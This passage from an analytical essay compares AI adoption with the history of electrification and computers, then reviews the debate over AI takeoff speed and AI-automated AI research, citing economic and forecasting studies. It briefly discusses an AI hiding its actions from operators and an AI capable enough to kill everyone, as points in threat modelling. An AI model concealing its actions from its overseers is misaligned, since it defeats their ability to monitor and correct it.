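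The Soviet Union copied the bomb in four years, but the Aztecs could not produce their own steel and horses in two. They used captured Spanish weapons against the Spanish, and Dyck mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced prisoners to make gunpowder. But neither empire had an iron industry or breeding herds, and the invaders already held their capitals. The length of a lead therefore matters less than whether its holder can take control before rivals catch up. Advance warning also matters. Kokotajlo contrasts the Incas with the Japanese government of 1853, which had heard from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming and kept its leaders well away from the visitors.

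Finally, the leader has to want to rule and be willing to risk a great deal for it. Cortés had defied his governor, so he faced ruin if he turned back, and he stood to become one of the richest men in the Spanish world if he won. Truman had to answer to allies and to voters who wanted the soldiers home. Small groups of adventurers can be more willing than great powers to gamble on conquest, because they have much less to lose and can keep most of what they win.

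## Electricity, computers and the adoption of AI

Electricity is a better guide than cavalry or atomic bombs to what happens when anyone can buy a powerful technology, because nobody used electric motors to conquer a country and the companies that made them wanted to sell them to everyone. American factories probably first ran machines on electric power in 1883, but their output per hour of work did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

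Economists call electricity, steam engines and computers general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions. Their benefits tend to come late because users have to change many other things before they gain much.

### Rebuilding the factory

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned iron shafts along the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. As Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the steps in the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

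Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so very little changed. From the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that they could switch off a department that had no work. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total costs.

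The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space that shafts had filled, and add a new wing without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had a commercial interest in the claim because he had co-founded a company that made electric motors, but productivity in American manufacturing did later rise, according to Devine's figures.

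| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of power for driving machinery | Under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Electric motors were rare in factories in 1899 but supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, yet output per hour grew by only a little over 1 per cent a year over that period. In the 1920s it grew by 5.6 per cent a year, and output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, began to rise.

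Many factories also adopted the moving assembly line in the 1920s, but the economic historian Paul David compared industries and found that the spread of small motors was strongly associated with the surge in productivity. The assembly line and small motors also went together, since it is hard to lay out a factory around the flow of work when shafts determine where the machines stand.

David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" made this history famous among economists. In passages that Pethokoukis quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), David says the delay came largely because old factories still worked well enough that replacing them would have lost money. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory. Devine adds that giving every machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving a group of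 machines with one motor, that toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and that most factories generated their own electricity until power companies could supply it cheaply. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

Part of the delay is simple arithmetic. Suppose a new method saves a fraction *g* of the inputs needed to make something, and a share *p* of all output comes from the new method. Average inputs per unit are then 1 − *gp*, and productivity grows at a rate of

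*gp′*/(1 − *gp*),

where *p′* is the yearly increase in the share. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, on which *p′* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Productivity growth then peaks when *p* equals (1 − √(1 − *g*))/*g*, which is always more than one half. If the new method saves 30 per cent, the peak comes when 54 per cent of output uses it. When only 5 per cent does, the contribution to growth is about a sixth as large. A technology can therefore be spreading fast and still be almost invisible in national statistics.

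### The computer puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972. It grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1972 to 1988, while companies were buying computers in large numbers, and by 0.8 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) considers three explanations. Statisticians may have missed some of the gains, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. Enthusiasts may have oversold computers, which were still a small part of what businesses owned. Or computers, like electric motors, may have needed a long and expensive reorganisation before they raised productivity.

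David preferred the last explanation. By his figures, computers provided less than 1 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 14 per cent in 1990. That put computers in the late 1980s roughly where factory electrification had been at the start of the century. Critics said that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had, but David replied that computers should be compared with small motors. The capacity of small motors, relative to all factory power, grew by about 26 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computer's share grew at almost exactly the same rate from 1979 to 1997.

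He also thought that the personal computer's generality had delayed the gains. In the 1980s it replaced machines built for one job, such as word processors, because buyers expected it to be more flexible. But many companies used their new computers as terminals for old mainframes, and workers lost time learning features they didn't need. So a general tool can replace specialised ones years before it makes its users much more productive.

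Productivity growth did pick up soon afterwards, about a quarter of a century after the first microprocessors. It was nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell back. David had warned against inferring the future path of computers from that of electricity, and he was right to, since the boom lasted only about a decade.

### Early arrival and shallow use

The United States is an unusually rich country. The economist Diego Comin and his co-authors gathered records of how much people in most of the world's countries used particular technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, over two centuries. In 2010, Comin and Bart Hobijn reported that, across 15 technologies and 166 countries, a country adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

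In 2018 Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguished how soon a technology arrives from how intensively people end up using it. Leaving out some details, their model says that

ln(use) = ln(intensity) + *f*(years since arrival),

where use is measured relative to the size of the economy and *f* is a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. If two countries differ only in arrival dates, the later one eventually almost catches up. If they differ in intensity, the gap never closes. A country can have had telephones for a century and still have very few of them.

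Comin and Mestieri found that the average delay before a technology reached a country fell from about 120 years for mechanised spinning to about 50 for electricity and about 15 for personal computers. Poor countries' delays came closer to those of rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. They concluded that late arrival explained much of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and shallow use much of it in the twentieth. The fall in delays is probably a little exaggerated, because a technology invented in the 1970s can't yet show a delay of a hundred years, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large fall.

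Anyone with a phone can now use a new AI model on the day of its release, unless a government or the developer blocks it. Comin's results suggest that such early access will be a poor predictor of who gains from AI.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built on this history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, individuals starting to use the products, and whole organisations and industries changing how they work. Invention can move very fast without speeding up the changes in organisations and industries, which depend on how quickly people, companies and laws adapt. They expect the economic transformation to take decades.

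They think progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested it on patients at one hospital system, it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly.

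Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. If they are right, no developer will suddenly gain enough power to rule, because hospitals, courts and armies will adopt its AI as gradually as anyone else's.

In September 2025 they clarified that calling AI normal did not mean that its effects would be small or predictable. That November they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence much sooner. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until it could do almost everything that people can do. They also agreed that it would stop being one if that happened soon. This concession turns much of the argument about diffusion into an argument about when AI will have certain abilities.

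### Does the best user win?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applied a similar idea to competition between countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, and that this depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant scientists. The usual view is that a country rises by inventing and dominating the most important new industries.

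His strongest example is from the late nineteenth century. Germany dominated synthetic dyes and produced the leading chemists, but the United States became the largest industrial power. American universities trained many mechanical engineers, and American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American companies used computers more widely, and Japan's growth stalled.

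Three industrial revolutions are a small sample from which to generalise. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant coal and iron, and the collapse of property and share prices contributed heavily to Japan's stagnation. But Ding's cases show that a country can lead an important new industry without becoming the leading power. If AI follows the same pattern, the country with the best models may gain less than the one that uses AI in the most workplaces.

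### Why AI might spread faster

Power companies had to install a motor at every machine, whereas an AI developer can replace the model behind a chatbot for all its users overnight. Before GPT-5 was released in August 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users on any given day used OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason, so users didn't have to learn anything, and the share rose to 7 per cent within days.

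It was still only 7 per cent, though, and each copy of a model needs computer chips and electricity to run. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, treats this as one of five tests of whether AI is still an ordinary technology, and thinks AI will remain limited as long as computing power, energy and data are scarce.

AI might also help to install itself. The closest precedent is the Detroit Edison Company, which in 1905 began lending motors to manufacturers and supplying engineers to fit them free of charge, because few factory owners knew how to get much out of them. An AI that can read a company's files and write the software to connect itself to old systems could do the engineers' job at many companies at once. It would still need someone to give it access and take responsibility for its mistakes.

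The most serious reply is that AI could replace the workers who would otherwise have to adapt to it. A motor was of little use until people reorganised their work around it, but an AI that could do a whole job might take the place of an employee, and firms already know how to hire employees. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that such an AI would be easier to bring into a company than a person, since it could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. If existing firms were slow to hire it, new firms with hardly any human staff could undercut them. Electrification offers some support for the idea that new firms would adopt AI faster, because power companies found it much easier to sell to businesses that were building new factories than to those that had already paid for steam engines. AI that could replace workers would also weaken Ding's argument, since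 a country with too few engineers could rent artificial ones.

Patel thought AI was replacing few workers mainly because it still lacked abilities that workers have, such as learning on the job, and less because institutions were slow to adopt it. His account and Narayanan and Kapoor's both predict modest effects now, but they imply different futures. Better models will help only gradually if institutions are the obstacle, but adoption could speed up abruptly if the obstacle is missing abilities and developers supply them.

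### How widely people use AI

AI has gained users faster than computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. About 20 per cent had used personal computers, and 30 per cent the internet, three years after the first mass-market version of each. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because a personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, while a chatbot is free to anyone with a phone.

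Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimated how many people spoke a language covered by at least one ready-made conversational model. Between 2020 and 2024 the number rose steeply from the start, whereas mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars spread slowly at first. The estimate counts people who could have used AI, whether or not they did, which is close to what Comin means by arrival.

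Bick and his co-authors found, however, that American workers were using generative AI for only 5.7 per cent of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.6 per cent of all working hours. That averages about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, and it raises output only if people spend the saved time on more work.

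Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In mid-2025 between 9 and 10 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Later that year the bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any part of the business, and about 18 per cent said they did. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey drew disproportionately on large companies. In it, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations used AI, but nearly two-thirds said their organisations had not begun to extend it across the whole business. The shares of firms using AI have probably risen since.

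Adoption also varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries and 14 per cent in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates led with 64 per cent. The United States, which builds most of the leading models, came 24th with 28 per cent. On Ding's account, this low ranking should worry Americans more than a rival's success on a benchmark, although a count of users does not show what they use AI for.

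The gap in intensity may widen, as it did with earlier technologies. Occhini and colleagues counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the worst-served languages gained about four. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These counts don't measure quality, and one large multilingual model can be more useful than thousands of small ones. But the tests that researchers publish for each language show the same concentration.

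### Writing more code, releasing a little more software

AI has gone furthest in software, so software is the best place to look for large effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread, and compared what happened next.

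The main measure of coding activity was the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone, to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced only 30 per cent more finished releases.

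Comparing the 180 per cent increase in commits with the 30 per cent increase in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The tools that raised releases by 30 per cent raised commits by 140 per cent, which is still a very large gap.

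Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. They model each stage of production as a combination of what comes from the stage before, *X*, and human effort, *H*. With equal weights, which are chosen here only to keep the numbers simple, output is

(½*X^ρ* + ½*H^ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Their results imply that *ρ* is about −3, which means that code is a poor substitute for human effort. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent when AI doubles the supply of code, and by only 26 per cent when AI supplies unlimited code. If code and human effort both double, output doubles. The need for human work therefore severely limits the gains from AI, unless AI can do that work too.

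Users may be a further bottleneck. More new apps have come out since 2025, but total use of new apps has not increased in any of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined. The study did not cover software that companies write for themselves, which may have improved more. Releases may also contain more than they used to. Software is in many ways an easy case for AI, so AI's effects elsewhere may be even smaller for now.

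Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working that companies designed before AI. Something similar happened in factories, where the first electric motors turned the old shafts. Demirer suggests smaller teams, with more people moved to the later stages.

### Productivity in late 2026

American output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). The preliminary estimate of growth in that quarter alone was 3.6 per cent at an annual rate. On 8 December the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised these figures to 2.4 and 4.9 per cent.

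Productivity rose by 1.2 per cent in three months, an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but quarterly figures vary a lot. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, clearly faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Much of the period since 2019 was also before ChatGPT's release. In manufacturing, productivity fell slightly over the past year.

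Economists disagree about whether AI is already affecting these numbers visibly. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thought in March 2026 that the effect had begun to appear, after an earlier upward revision. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that economists and policymakers still expect large gains from AI. Both could be right. If AI adds half a percentage point a year, roughly what workers' reports of time saved imply, the gain is worthwhile but hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth.

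So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. AI has arrived much faster than electricity or computers did, but most people use it lightly, and even programmers, who use it heavily, have made large gains at one stage of their work but only small gains in finished products. Slow institutions and AI's missing abilities explain this about equally well, but only slow institutions would keep the transformation slow once AI can do whole jobs. The history of electricity can't settle which explanation is right, because electric motors could never manage a factory, as AI might.

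A few developments would count strongly against the view that AI is a normal technology. One would be if releases and use of new software began to rise as fast as the amount of code, without companies adding reviewers. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without supervision, and for AI that does more than half of AI research. A normal technology could raise national productivity growth above 3 per cent for several years, which would match the best decades of the twentieth century, but growth of 5 or 6 per cent a year across the whole economy would be new. Productivity in American factories grew that fast in the 1920s, but only after forty years of preparation.

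## AI that speeds up AI research, and the dispute over takeoff speed

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own products, and one of their main uses for AI is building better AI. Electric motors raised factory output but didn't design better motors. If AI can improve itself, each improvement could speed up the next, and the forty years that American factories needed would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

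The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described this possibility in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought someone would probably build the first such machine before 2000. People now often call the process recursive self-improvement.

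Good's argument is a reason to expect improvement, but gives little indication of how fast it would be. A machine that designs better than its makers may face a harder design problem than they did. Progress accelerates if the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and otherwise dwindles.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" lasting weeks or hours, while Hanson expected a shared acceleration. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that understood its own program could improve it, use its greater ability to find further improvements, and soon outthink everyone else on Earth. He also thought intelligence depended mostly on having the right algorithms, so one small project might build such an AI on a computer in a basement.

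Hanson expected AI to advance through many small contributions from many organisations, which would sell, copy or borrow one another's work. AI systems, their owners and the wider economy would speed up together. People call this view gradual because no project would leap ahead of the rest, but Hanson also thought, based on his work on growth modes, that world output might one day double within weeks.

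Christiano's 2018 position overlaps with both. He expects AI to improve AI and growth to become explosive, but without a sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to transform the economy. He therefore expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a slightly worse technology can have far smaller effects. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, was not accurate enough to replace much laboratory work, but its successor was. Regulation can also prevent a merely good AI from changing much. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to stay fairly ordinary until an AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone. Christiano's argument seems stronger for abilities that companies can sell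 as they improve, and Yudkowsky's for abilities that are nearly worthless below a threshold. Concealment is one such ability, because an AI that can hide only 95 per cent of its actions from its operators will probably get caught.

### How the predictions have fared

Nobody can check whether the main prediction is right until a takeoff has happened. But Yudkowsky and Hanson supported their views with claims about how AI would develop, and later events have settled some of those claims.

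Yudkowsky better predicted which approach would work. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, and he thought software copies of human brains were slightly more likely than human-designed AI to arrive first. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc and expected AI before brain copies. Almost nothing in today's leading models comes from Cyc or from work on copying brains.

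Hanson's predictions about what AI would need were more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Hanson expected hardware and a vast store of knowledge to matter more than brilliant new designs. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. The computing power that developers used in their largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the striking results depended on it. Language models also get much of their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing.

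Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how easily AIs could share improvements. Yudkowsky thought AIs would differ too much to share them easily, which would keep an intelligence explosion local. Hanson replied that technologies usually start in many forms and then converge. He was mostly right, because leading models now use variants of one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help many companies at once. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the difficulty of transferring what a trained model has learned. Engineers can merge some networks by averaging their internal settings, but this works best when the networks began from the same partly trained version.

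Christiano and Yudkowsky later estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. By Bayes' rule, this should roughly double the odds of Yudkowsky's outlook against Christiano's, which is a modest shift.

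Economic growth can't separate them yet. Both views allow for ordinary growth now, and Christiano's four-year doubling could still begin.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers often reduce the question of whether progress would accelerate to a single number, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency (the amount of useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

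Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers share that work, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

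times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last. If it is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer, and progress gradually slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to reach infinity |
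|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 55 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 15 months | 16 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the acceleration is modest at first. Efficiency rises 32-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold at a constant pace. But each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 4.6 years.

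Software for any given computer can only become so efficient, and *r* must fall to zero as researchers approach that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above human level, because people became intelligent enough for science only recently and a human learns with far less computation than a large AI model uses.

A fizzle could still be alarming. Eth and Davidson think that full automation might cut the first doubling of efficiency to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in roughly ten months, starting from AI that could already do everything its developers do.

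### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though they consider this figure especially unreliable.

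The research group Epoch has made more careful estimates for particular fields. Its central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Epoch measures effort by the number of researchers, so its estimates would be off if researchers' average ability had changed.

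These figures leave out new abilities and many of the improvements developers make after a model's main training run. Eth and Davidson allow for both and put *r* between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers gained computing power for experiments every year and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not. This range includes both explosion and fizzle, and the adjustments are rough judgements large enough to move *r* from one to the other.

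Later work has not narrowed the range. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and assume that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They think it about 60 per cent likely that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would fit in more than ten. They acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so this is not an independent check.

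### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, so a laboratory with a million artificial researchers might spend most of its time waiting for computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

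where *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *C* is computing power for research. Doubling both doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent.

This greatly affects the feedback loop. If *r* measures the return on labour and computing power together, and computing power stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 22 per cent longer than the last, instead of 11 per cent less time. An explosion would require *r* to be above about 1.8.

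Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. Small experiments can also be informative. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But these savings will not help much if researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the latest one.

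Greenblatt's formula may also be too optimistic, because it allows extra labour to make up for scarce computers without limit. This assumption matters at least as much as the disputed value of *r*. If labour and computing power substitute for each other as poorly as code and human effort did in Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up progress by only 26 per cent. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested the assumption in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that labour could replace computing power fairly well in their main analysis, but not when they allowed for the growing size of the largest models.

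Training takes time as well. If each new generation needs a three-month training run, a laboratory can produce at most four a year, however many researchers it has. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. They could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, perhaps by giving it better tools. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

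A data centre also lacks many of the problems that a general reasoner has to solve. A model can practise programming millions of times overnight, but it can't get ten years' experience of running a hospital that quickly. Automated research might therefore produce an AI that is far better than humans at programming and mathematics, but much less capable at work that people learn slowly from experience.

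### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude had taken over 26 per cent of the work, and people had spent the time they saved on the rest, research would have gone about 35 per cent faster. The share is rising quickly. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August reaches 100 per cent in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90 per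 cent around the start of 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder.

Choosing which experiments are worth running may be a hard task. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they caught up with the best human attempts about four months before Opus 5.5's result.

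This weakens the view that a shortage of computers will hold AI back, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is much like having 2.3 times as many computers. It also weakens the idea that people will always have better research judgement than AI. But eight problems are a small sample, and a company also has to decide which problems to work on.

### Is AI progress accelerating?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. They found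 no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the following year.

The acceleration surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

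The size of the effect is very uncertain. Progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR's staff analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so it had an interest in appearing to be near an explosion. Still, METR could disclose the redactions, and it says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

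Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, after allowing for the effect of extra computers. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computers, which also speed up research. His figure is the better guide to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, where there would be no extra computers. For the acceleration so far, one could still give AI indirect credit for the extra computers, since it made them worth buying.

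Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

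Todd's results give good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will soon slow down. They are weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because progress can exceed forecasts without accelerating. They also support Christiano's view, because AI became a very large business before it could do all of its developers' research. Todd counts about $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026.

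### The case for expecting an explosion

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The automated researchers would help build better successors, so the effective workforce would keep growing. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote the paper with colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist, and a co-founder of Anthropic.

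The figure of millions is plausible because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. But they warn that early systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people until they became more efficient.

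Chan and colleagues think the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hardest to automate, but they do not claim to be certain. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they list computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and long training runs as things that could prevent such an explosion. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and prepare ways to slow research before any of this happens.

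Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has the same advantages that helped models progress quickly in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In a passage that Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel attributes this progress to persistence, an ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and the chance to practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check.

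AI research has some of these features. A program can measure whether a new training method works better, much as it can check a proof. But checking a proof usually takes little computing power, while testing a training method at full size can occupy a data centre for months. Patel's comparison therefore works best for research that small experiments can settle. Eth and Davidson's reply about computing power depends on the same condition.

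### Objections from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that people who predict an explosion rely on the assumption that AI's intelligence would keep growing very fast for a long time. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs much more evidence than Good or his successors have offered. He expects ideas to become harder to find, the slowest part of the research process to hold back the rest, and physical limits to constrain growth. He also rejects the inference that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

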